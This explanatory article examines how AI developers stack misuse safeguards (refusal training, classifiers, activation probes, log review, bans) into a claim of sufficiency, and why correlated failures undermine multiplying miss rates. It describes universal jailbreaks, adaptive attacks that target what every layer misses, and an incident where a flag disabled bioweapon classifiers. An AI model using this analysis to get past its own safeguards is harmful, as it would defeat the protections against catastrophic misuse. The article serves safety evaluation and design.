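# How AI developers combine layered misuse safeguards into one claim of sufficiency

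## What the layers are and what the overall claim says

AI developers usually combine several safeguards to keep a capable model from helping someone cause severe harm. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, run separate classifiers on user inputs and model outputs, review logs, ban accounts and restrict who may use less guarded versions. Each safeguard that a misuse attempt must get past is called a layer. Before release, the developer has to decide whether the layers together reduce the risk of misuse enough to justify deployment. The sufficiency claim is the judgement that they do, and the developer sets out its evidence and reasoning for that claim in a safeguards report.

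Combining strong layers does not guarantee strong overall protection. Two layers that each stop 90 of every 100 harmful attempts might together stop 99, or only 90 if the same attempts get past both. The figure of 99 assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that knowing one layer failed does not help predict whether another will. Developers may state this assumption, justify it, find a way to avoid it, or rely on it without saying so.

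### From a capability test to a claim of sufficiency

The chain starts with tests of what a model can do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets certain levels of ability in advance as Capability Thresholds. One of them, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that reaches this threshold must meet AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which consists of a security standard against theft of the model and a deployment standard against misuse. The layers have to meet the deployment standard, which requires robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

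If the company cannot show that a model is safely below the threshold, it has to treat the model as having crossed it. Claude Opus 4 came under ASL-3 in this way. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. This was below the company's ASL-3 marker of 2.8, but the company was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger safeguards. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4, at 1.70 times, stayed under the lighter standard.

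The safeguards assessment comes next. Version 2.2 lists seven things to show: a map of the threats, defence in depth, red-teaming (tests in which people play the attacker), rapid repair of any breach, monitoring, rules for trusted users, and coverage of models that a partner hosts. Anthropic makes the case in a Safeguards Report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether it succeeds. They share the decision with the board before going ahead and must revisit the safeguards at least once a year. In one published example, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm and did not quantify the risk.

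OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the same order. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before deployment, a model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. At both companies, the people who decide whether safeguards are sufficient work for the developer.

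Anthropic has since come to rely more on the overall argument about risk. It no longer organises its case around compliance with a fixed safety level, although it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Since February 2026, its Risk Reports have covered most of what used to appear in its Safeguards Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. In the February report, Anthropic judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon was "very low but not negligible". This judgment is about the risk that remains after all the safeguards, so nobody could check it by looking at one layer.

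### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose someone with little training wants a model's help with a step in making a biological weapon. Access controls, the rules on who may use a model or a less restricted version of it, apply before that person asks anything. They are based on the person and the organisation rather than on the text of a conversation. Before exempting a customer from the classifiers, Anthropic's staff manually review the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. They can then grant, refuse or narrow access. The control fails when the wrong person passes the vetting or steals a vetted customer's credentials. There is a limit to how strict it can be, because some life scientists need answers that the classifiers block, and manual vetting is slow. In February 2026 Anthropic listed one life-sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions,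 a few hundred exempt users elsewhere, and a government product on classified networks.

For most users, the access rules just apply the ordinary safeguards, so they are easy to overlook, but a mistake in them can remove several later layers at once. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 contractors had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". The flag was a common cause, meaning a single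 fact or event that makes several layers fail together, and testing the blocking or the logging on ordinary traffic would not have revealed it.

An ordinary user's question goes to an input classifier, a separate model that scores the request and can block it. The question also goes to the main model, which the developer has trained to decline harmful requests (refusal training). The classifier fails when it passes a harmful request, and refusal training fails when the main model helps with one anyway. Refusal training needs no second model at run time, but too much of it makes the main model refuse legitimate questions from students and physicians.

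Refusal training alone has a poor record. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that many publicly known universal jailbreaks get around the refusals of most models that lack classifiers. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards for most harmful questions in a domain. Anthropic worries more about these than about jailbreaks that work only once because it expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, though it is somewhat uncertain about this. If one short session could give enough help, a jailbreak that worked once would matter much more.

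If the model begins to answer, an output classifier scores the answer and can block it. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 described a version that updates its score as the model produces each token (a word or part of one), so that the user does not have to wait for a check on the finished text. An output classifier can fail by passing harmful text or by not running. Anthropic considers an outage in which harmful questions get answers to be similar to, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak is available.

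Newer designs separate input checks from output checks less clearly. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first runs a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations and needs little compute. It escalates the exchange to a second, external classifier only when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. The second stage reduces computing costs and false alarms, but it cannot catch attempts that the probe scores too low, because those attempts never reach it. Counting the two stages as successive barriers would therefore overstate the protection.

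False alarms and added computation limit how strict all such classifiers can be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and took 23.7 per cent more computation to run. The 2026 system refused 0.05 per cent of production queries and needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange. A ratio of the two refusal figures would mean little, because the first is an increase across conversations and the second is a share of queries. At the 2026 rate, a service with ten million queries a day would still refuse 5,000 of them, and most of the people affected would presumably be harmless. Compared with the single classifier, the 2026 system had high-risk vulnerabilities about 43 per cent less often, but it refused 0.050 per cent of queries rather than 0.038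 per cent.

Dangerous and legitimate science overlap, and more efficient engineering will not change that. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers worked from toxic components of snake venom, and warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The overlap affects how independent the layers are, as well as how strict they can be, because refusal training, the input classifier and the output classifier all work from the same conversation. A dangerous request that passes convincingly for research is likely to be hard for each of them to detect.

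### After an answer gets out

No later layer can take back an answer once it has reached the user. Log review examines finished conversations without delaying the user, so a developer can use slower, stronger models and look across many conversations at once. Anthropic's 2024 plan had a small model scan the traffic and a larger one examine anything suspicious. Log review can expose an account or a new jailbreak and supply examples for retraining the classifiers. It fails when it misses the misuse or finds it too late, and it cannot work where no logs exist, as on the contractor platforms.

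How much a developer can review depends on cost, staff time and how useful the results are. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had "de-emphasized" this kind of monitoring, which had been part of its safeguards plan nine months earlier, because it had not found it actionable enough to prioritise. The company still plans to look for patterns. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it aims to automate investigations across many users by January 2027, starting with cyber attacks. It reasons that blocking individual outputs does not stop a coordinated operation.

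Account enforcement acts on users rather than conversations. The developer warns, suspends, bans or reports people whose activity it has flagged. Most flags come from other layers, so enforcement tends to miss what those layers miss. It also fails when a harmful user keeps an account or returns with a new one. The risk of banning people wrongly limits how strict the developer can be. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. These totals cover every kind of policy breach, so they can't be used to estimate how many would-be weapon makers the company catches. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the operations that the company's investigators disrupted, and mentions that they shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

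Refusal training and the classifiers prevent answers, while log review and enforcement limit how long a successful attacker can carry on. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets, which helps it find and repair weaknesses. It made the same distinction between prevention and detection in 2025, when it explained how it met its own requirement of defence in depth. A preventive layer can be measured by the share of harmful attempts it misses, but measuring detection requires knowing how many answers an attacker collects before somebody notices and closes the gap. Detection may help a lot against a project that takes months and hardly at all against a single decisive answer. Fast repair is also hard to promise, and by February 2026 Anthropic had to concede that repairs to privately discovered jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped.

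### Defence in depth and what the policy asks for

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards one behind another so that no single failure leads to disaster. The idea comes from the military, where an army that holds several lines can keep fighting after it loses the first. Nuclear engineers adopted it for reactors, where the fuel cladding, the pressure vessel and the containment building each hold back radioactive material. The psychologist James Reason later gave it its best-known illustration, a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In Reason's account the holes are not purely random, because decisions about design, staffing or budgets, often made long before the accident, can leave lasting gaps. One such decision could weaken several slices.

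Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy calls for layers "each designed to catch misuse attempts that might pass through previous barriers". This describes a sequence but doesn't require the layers to be independent. The company could satisfy it without showing that a later layer catches any particular share of what the earlier ones missed, or that the layers fail for different reasons. The policy's example is a high overall recall rate, the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards catch in total, but it doesn't specify how the layers should achieve that rate. Another of the seven criteria calls for red-teaming systems in the form users can access. A thorough enough test of that kind would make independence less pressing, since it would measure the layers' combined performance directly, but a footnote leaves the hours, the level of access and the pass mark undecided.

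Some of the dependence between layers is deliberate. Anthropic planned in 2024 to retrain its real-time classifiers using results from log review, reported jailbreaks and red-teaming. This is sensible, but it means that an attack overlooked in log review may also be missing from the classifiers' training examples.

A developer can combine separate layers into one claim in three ways. It can multiply the layers' miss rates (the share of harmful attempts that each fails to stop), which is valid only if the layers fail independently. It can add up the time, skill and money an attacker would need to defeat the whole stack and compare the total with what likely attackers have. This assumes that work done to defeat one layer does not help defeat the next. Or it can list the routes by which someone could obtain lasting help and argue that each is unlikely. Anthropic used the third method in both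 May 2025 and February 2026, but the February report left out a route, the contractor platforms.

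## How miss rates combine, and what independence assumes

Multiplying miss rates is the quickest way to turn tests of separate layers into a miss rate for the whole stack. If two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂ and fail independently, their joint miss rate (the share of misuse attempts that both miss) is p₁ × p₂. Two layers that each miss 10 per cent would then miss 1 per cent together, and a third such layer would reduce that to 0.1 per cent.

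Assuming independence is convenient because a developer can test each layer alone and multiply the miss rates, so several mediocre layers produce a low combined miss rate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes the same reasoning for the gates that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Fixed rules that miss 13.4 per cent of dangerous actions and a language model judge that misses 10.5 per cent would together miss about 1.4 per cent if their errors were independent.

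Without assuming independence, a developer who knows only that two layers each miss 10 per cent of misuse attempts can conclude only that together they miss between zero and 10 per cent. The developer therefore can't claim more protection than the best single layer gives without evidence about how the failures overlap.

### Correlation and the conditional miss rate

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out the exact relation for two layers that face the same attempts:

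joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same attempts, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The formula rearranges the standard definition of correlation. Its first term is the product rule, and its second corrects for overlap. If each layer misses 10 per cent of attempts, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 1 per cent plus 9 per cent times ρ.

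| Correlation (ρ) | Joint miss rate | Conditional miss rate of the second layer | Attempts that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 100 |

If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attempts, even a correlation of 0.1 between their misses, which many people would call weak, lets through nearly twice as many attempts as the product rule predicts. A correlation of 0.5 lets through 5.5 times as many. The relative error grows as the layers improve. At a correlation of 0.5, two layers that each miss 1 per cent have a joint miss rate of about 0.5 per cent, which is about fifty times the prediction.

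The conditional miss rate in the third column is the joint miss rate divided by p₁, which gives the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer also misses. Under independence it equals the second layer's ordinary miss rate. At a correlation of 0.5, a second layer that stops 90 per cent of all harmful attempts stops only 45 per cent of those that get past the first. It is still worth having, since it reduces the number of attempts that get through from 100 in every thousand to 55. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a correlated layer adds protection as long as it blocks anything that the other admits. But a developer who assumed independence would wrongly claim a reduction from 100 to 10.

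Conditional miss rates also work for longer stacks. The combined miss rate is the first layer's miss rate, times the second's rate among attempts that beat the first, times the third's rate among attempts that beat both, and so on. This product is exact and doesn't assume the layers are independent. In practice, though, few test attempts get past two good layers, so the third layer's rate must be estimated from a small sample.

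Testing layers in pairs does not establish that all of them fail independently. Three layers could each miss 10 per cent of misuse attempts, and each pair could jointly miss 1 per cent, as independence predicts, but all three could still miss the same 1 per cent. That is ten times the 0.1 per cent that the product rule gives for three layers.

A developer could also truthfully report a low correlation for a second layer that adds no protection. If two layers have different miss rates, ρ cannot reach 1. Yang gives its maximum as √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller rate. If one layer misses 1 per cent of attempts and the other misses 20 per cent, the maximum is about 0.2, and at that value the weaker layer stops nothing that the stronger one misses.

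### Why separately built layers fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that developing programs separately does not by itself make their failures independent. In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers proposed making critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. The finding is relevant to safeguards because layers built by different teams, with no contact between them, can also seem likely to have unrelated weaknesses.

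Their model starts from the difficulty of each input. Imagine all the programs that developers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on that particular input is θ(x) squared, so for a known input the failures are independent. Nobody knows which input will come next, however, so the overall rate is an average of these squares. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

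joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unreasonable to expect in most applications. They also warned against treating rare failures as a sign of independence, since programs that handle nearly every input correctly may still fail together on the few that are hard.

The effect can be large for safeguards. Suppose that 90 per cent of harmful requests are plainly worded and each layer misses 1 per cent of them, while the other 10 per cent are well disguised and each layer misses 91 per cent. Each layer then misses 10 per cent overall (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%), and the two together miss about 8.3 per cent (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91²). The correlation between their misses is 0.81, even though neither layer influences the other. A request that the first layer misses has a 91 per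 cent chance of being disguised, so the second layer mostly receives requests that it handles badly. A third layer of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate only to 7.5 per cent, and ten layers would still miss 3.9 per cent.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) emphasises that the model generously assumes programs fail independently on each separate input, which real teams might never achieve. Even so, their failures are correlated overall. In the paper's small worked example, one program fails on 0.58 per cent of demands. The product rule predicts that a pair would fail together on about 0.0034 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.37 per cent. The example is a protection system in which either program can shut down a plant, just as any single layer in a misuse stack can block a request.

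In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a majority-vote system needed seventeen versions to get its failure probability below one in a billion. It would have needed five if the versions had failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice and chose the distribution themselves, so the example illustrates how wrong the product rule can be but doesn't establish how wrong it usually is.

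Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

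Individually, the programs were very good. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from the two universities shared faults with each other, so a common teacher could not explain the pattern.

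The faults show how programmers who never speak to each other can make the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which causes errors when a computer works with limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. That oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

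About half of all the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that ordinary testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If the same happens with safeguards, red-teaming could strengthen each layer while making the remaining failures more alike.

The experiment used students, short programs and a single problem, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other applications. Littlewood and colleagues point out that redundancy still helped on average, with majority-vote systems of three versions about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the individual programs. A sufficiency claim is always about one particular stack, so an average gain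 from redundancy does not support a precise sufficiency claim.

### Designing layers to fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw their programs from the same population, so inputs that are hard for one are hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and allowed the teams to use deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance between the patterns. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Layers with negative covariance fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

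Suppose that half of all harmful attempts use technical jargon and the other half spread a request over a long conversation. One layer misses 19 per cent of the jargon attempts and 1 per cent of the long conversations, and the other layer has the opposite rates. Each layer misses 10 per cent of attempts overall, as in the earlier example. If the layers fail independently within each kind of attempt, both miss only 0.19 per cent of attempts, less than a fifth of the 1 per cent that the product rule gives.

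*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) distinguishes several ways to seek this kind of benefit. Designers can keep the layers apart so that one team's misunderstanding does not spread to another, but this can at best make the layers' failures independent. They can require different methods without knowing exactly how the weaknesses will differ. Or, if they know enough about the threats, they can make each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. Only this last approach relies on knowing how particular layers fail. It is demanding because two layers that look very different may still be weak against the same attempts.

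Access controls may fail in different cases than classifiers do, because clever wording doesn't help a person pass an identity check. But the two kinds of failure could still be correlated across attackers, because how hard an attempt is to stop also depends on who is behind it. A well-funded group may be better than a lone novice both at disguising requests and at obtaining a vetted customer's credentials.

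### One cause, several failures

In the difficulty model nothing breaks, and each layer simply does badly on the same hard cases. Failures from a common cause need separate treatment. Reliability engineers often use the beta factor, which Yang defines as the conditional probability that such a cause takes out the other channels too. In the simplest version, a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from causes that affect every layer, and the rest are independent. For two layers with the same miss rate p,

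joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p and β both at 10 per cent, the formula gives a joint miss rate of about 1.8 per cent, not far above the product rule's 1 per cent. The gap is proportionally wider for much stronger layers. If each layer misses one attempt in a thousand and β stays at 10 per cent, the product rule predicts one joint miss in a million, but the formula gives about one in ten thousand. Adding more layers exposed to the same cause cannot bring the joint miss rate below βp. Someone still has to supply a value for β. Industrial safety rules set conditions that a layer must meet before engineers may count it as independent.

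Misuse safeguards could miss the same attacks for several reasons. For example, a developer may use the same collection of example attacks to train the main model to refuse and the classifiers to block. Any kind of attack missing from the collection is then unfamiliar to both. Anthropic plans to retrain classifiers on what log review finds, which deliberately creates a similar link between those two safeguards.

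A shared definition of harm is harder to notice. Refusal training, classifiers and human reviewers may all allow a dangerous activity if the policy leaves it out. The testers probably work from the same policy, so they would not count this as a miss, and every measured miss rate would be too low.

Shared failures may also occur because the layers use similar underlying models. A classifier built from a language model much like the one it guards may misread the same strange phrasing. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that shared failures could arise even where the layers use different methods and mostly share no training data. In the stack they examined, every layer was wrapped around the same target model, whose safety behaviour depends heavily on the first few words it generates. An input that disturbs this behaviour could also cause errors in a filter or a probe that relies on the model's internal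 signals. They treat this as a hypothesis, because a correlation could equally arise if some harmful requests are harder to stop than others.

Account enforcement depends more directly on the classifiers if bans follow from classifier flags. Suppose a developer bans 80 per cent of the accounts that its classifiers flag. An attempt that passes the classifiers without a flag does not prompt a ban, so the conditional miss rate of enforcement is close to 100 per cent. Multiplying the classifiers' miss rate by 20 per cent would understate the combined miss rate, because the 80 per cent figure describes attempts that the classifiers have already caught. Enforcement could still help over a series of attempts by removing a user who fails many times before succeeding, but measuring that benefit requires a different method.

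Outages are the simplest case of layers failing together. If two layers each miss 10 per cent and normally fail independently, a fault that switches off both for 1 per cent of the time raises the joint miss rate from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. About half of all joint misses then come from the fault, and tests run while the system is working would never find those misses. The flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a fault of this kind.

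### When an attacker chooses the requests

All these rates are averages over some mix of attempts. In reliability work, nature or ordinary use determines the mix, but with misuse the attackers control it. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about intrusion detectors, programs that watch computer networks for hostile activity, and their argument applies to classifiers with little change.

In the earlier example, where well-disguised requests made up a tenth of the total, the pair of layers missed 8.3 per cent. An attacker who works out which requests are hard to detect will send only those, and the same two layers will then miss 83 per cent. The layers fail independently within the disguised requests, so the correlation there is zero and the product rule gives the right answer, 0.91 × 0.91. The result is high because each layer alone misses 91 per cent of these requests. The pair with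 opposite strengths misses only 0.19 per cent of attempts, whichever kind the attacker chooses. Each layer in both pairs has an average miss rate of 10 per cent, so a reader given only those averages could not tell the pairs apart.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring performance by type of attack. If at least one of the two layers has a nearly constant miss rate within each type, the layers' rates can safely be multiplied within that type. The developer then adds up the results, weighted by how common each type is expected to be. This method requires many more measurements and a sound classification of attacks. Even if the layers are not independent within a type, their joint miss rate for that type cannot exceed the better layer's. This limit is 1 per cent for the pair with opposite strengths. For the pair that struggles with disguised requests, it is 91 per cent on the type an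 attacker would choose.

Some security specialists object to using probabilities here, arguing that attacks are deliberate, not random. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender is still uncertain about what is coming, even if the attacker isn't, and that probability is the appropriate way to express that uncertainty. They accept that the numbers will often depend on expert judgement and that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. Their argument therefore supports using probability to compare designs and expose the assumptions behind a judgement, but not treating a guess about future attackers as a measured frequency.

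Adaptive attackers also make correlation harder to measure. A tester might attack two layers separately, adapting the prompts to each, and then check whether the same harmful tasks succeeded against both. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that this shows which tasks are vulnerable but does not measure the ρ in the formula, because the two layers received different prompts. A classifier that examines meaning may easily catch a prompt that was written to pass a fluency filter. Running identical prompts through both layers does measure ρ, but only for those prompts.

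Neither result predicts what happens when someone attacks the whole stack. A prompt that gets past every layer may be much harder to find than prompts that each get past one layer. But one layer may alter the text before it reaches the next, which could help the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat the stack's miss rate as a separate quantity, which a tester can find only by attacking the whole stack.

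### What a very small product is worth

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much can depend on assuming that failures are independent. It considers ten safety techniques, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, and supposes that disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten. The numbers are hypothetical, and the paper is about alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems themselves behave safely, rather than barriers against human misuse. The same arithmetic applies to any set of protections.

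Even a little doubt about independence greatly raises the estimated probability of disaster. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the ten failures are independent and gives a 1 per cent chance to perfect correlation. The overall probability of disaster is then about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which is ten million times the original figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the failures are correlated. Making each technique slightly more reliable would hardly change the result, but better evidence about shared failures could change it a great deal.

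Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer techniques whose failures differ from those of existing ones, even if the new techniques are somewhat less reliable. The same holds for a developer adding a second layer to one that misses 10 per cent. A candidate that misses only 5 per cent by itself, but 40 per cent of what gets past the first layer, leaves a joint miss rate of 4 per cent. A candidate that misses 30 per cent by itself, independently of the first layer, leaves 3 per cent. Testing each candidate alone would favour the one that misses 5 per cent, although it leaves the higher joint miss rate.

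Yang proposes a way to express the overlap as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of p₁p₂). The result, n, is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For two layers that each miss 10 per cent, n is 2 if their misses are independent, 1.26 if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 1 if they overlap completely. In the example with disguised requests, n is 1.08 for two layers and only 1.4 for ten. If n is above the actual number of layers, the layers fail together less often than independent layers would.

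Complete overlap gives a value of 1 only if all the miss rates are equal. In general the lowest possible value, which Yang calls the floor, is ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g). For one layer that misses 1 per cent and another that misses 20 per cent, the floor is 1.48. If these layers overlapped completely, a developer who reported "about one and a half layers" might seem to claim that the weaker layer helped when it did not. Yang therefore reports the floor beside each value and also rescales the result so that 0 stands for complete overlap and 1 for independence. If a test finds no joint misses, the formula gives no estimate, and the tester can state only a lower limit that depends on the sample size.

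The measure describes how much the layers overlap, not how much protection they provide. Two independent layers that each miss 10 per cent of attempts score 2, while two completely overlapping layers that each miss 1 per cent score 1, yet both pairs let through 1 per cent of attempts. The score also depends on the cases used to calculate it. Yang used collections of written actions, with no attacker adapting to the gates, and warns that even a value near 2 offers no assurance against someone who targets the cases that both layers miss.

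## What measurements show about layers failing together

Security guidance for language models routinely recommends stacking safeguards, on the theory that different safeguards make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed say nobody had tested this theory for any pair of safeguards, so they built a stack of seven and attacked it. They used small open models, which outside researchers can add any safeguards to.

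### Seven safeguards and an adaptive attacker

In their main experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed protected Vicuna-7B, which has weak refusal training. They chose the weaker model because if a safeguard never fails, nobody can tell whether its failures coincide with another's. In a second round, they protected Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses much more readily.

Two of the seven safeguards inspect the wording of a prompt. A likelihood filter flags text to which the model assigns a low probability, and an anomaly filter flags unusual tokens. A guard model with eight billion parameters classifies prompts and answers against a safety policy, and is the closest of the seven to the classifiers in a commercial stack. Two probes read the protected model's internal activations, one early in the network and one midway through. A refusal-priming prompt instructs the model to decline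 harmful requests. The last safeguard, a perturbation aggregator, runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and returns a refusal or a compliant answer, depending on which the majority produced.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two families of automated attack, a genetic search and a search driven by a language model, to try to elicit 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. Both adapted their prompts to the safeguard they faced and had more access to the system's inner workings than a customer of a commercial service would. Each search ran three times from independent starting points, and an automated grader judged whether the answers were harmful.

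The genetic search succeeded on 74 per cent of attempts against Vicuna with no safeguard. The guard model cut that to 3 per cent and the perturbation aggregator to 65 per cent. The other five safeguards made no detectable difference, as the attack succeeded between 72 and 75 per cent of the time with each.

Some of those five safeguards did well in easier tests. The probe midway through the network blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but none of the prompts that the genetic search had adapted to it. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt in a test with one ready-made attack, but none from the genetic search. A miss rate for either safeguard therefore means little without a description of the attack used in the test.

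### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Researchers could measure three things to learn whether two layers fail together. The first, which Alotaibi and Ahmed call behaviour-level co-vulnerability, is whether an attacker can get the same harmful behaviours past each layer, using whatever prompts work best against that layer. The second, prompt-level co-failure, is whether both layers miss the same prompt. This is the quantity in the correlation formula for joint miss rates. The third, the assembled-stack residual, is the share of attacks that succeed against all the layers together.

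None of these quantities predicts another, because layers attacked separately receive different prompts, and an attacker who faces the whole stack can look for prompts that neither of the other tests included. Single-layer tests can supply the first two, but only a whole-stack test measures the third, which is the one a sufficiency claim is about.

### A correlation that appears without any safeguards

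For the first quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 behaviours the genetic search obtained past each safeguard, then correlated the results between safeguards. The correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 among the fifteen pairs without the guard model. These are large in terms of their effect on joint miss rates, and a reader could take them as proof that the safeguards share blind spots.

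But two runs of the same attack against Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620, based on three comparisons that ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Some behaviours are easy to get out of the model and others are hard, so any two runs will tend to succeed on the same ones. Five of the fifteen pairs were above 0.620, the highest by only 0.026, and the typical uncertainty interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish any pair from the same attack run twice.

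Alotaibi and Ahmed then estimated how much of the association comes from the difficulty of the behaviours. They measured how often each behaviour got through with no safeguard and held that rate constant. The average correlation among the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71 per cent. Using a second method, they fitted a statistical model to all the runs and attributed 83 per cent of the association to difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for software.

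The safeguards' failures overlap, so a developer who multiplied their miss rates would get the combined rate badly wrong, whatever the cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a shared mechanism, because all seven safeguards surround the same model, but their measurements can be explained without one. They suggest testing the idea by deepening the model's safety training while leaving the safeguards unchanged, and seeing whether the correlations fall.

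The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. These are low, as a designer would want, but they are weak evidence that the guard has different weaknesses. It stopped nearly everything, so there were only a handful of failures to compare with those of the others. A developer with a very effective classifier would have the same difficulty, because the better a layer is, the less a test of this kind can reveal about how its failures overlap with those of other layers.

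Grading errors do not seem to explain the result. When the automated grader judged the same answer again, its verdict differed 4.7 per cent of the time, and it sometimes gave no verdict. One of the researchers labelled 618 mostly difficult answers by hand and found more of them harmful than the automated graders had. When the hand labels replaced the automated ones, the correlation between unprotected runs fell slightly to 0.594, and no pair outside the guard model had a higher correlation.

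### Identical prompts and safeguards that do nothing

To measure the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from all the genetic searches in one round, 800 in total, and ran each one through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 on these prompts, compared with 0.582 when each was attacked separately.

The two layers had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on whatever Vicuna answered. Normally, a correlation of 1 would suggest that two layers share every weakness. Two other safeguards, the anomaly filter and the probe midway through the network, blocked 7 and 30 prompts respectively. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed the problem because they had also run the prompts through the model with no safeguard, and they recommend that anyone making this kind of comparison do the same.

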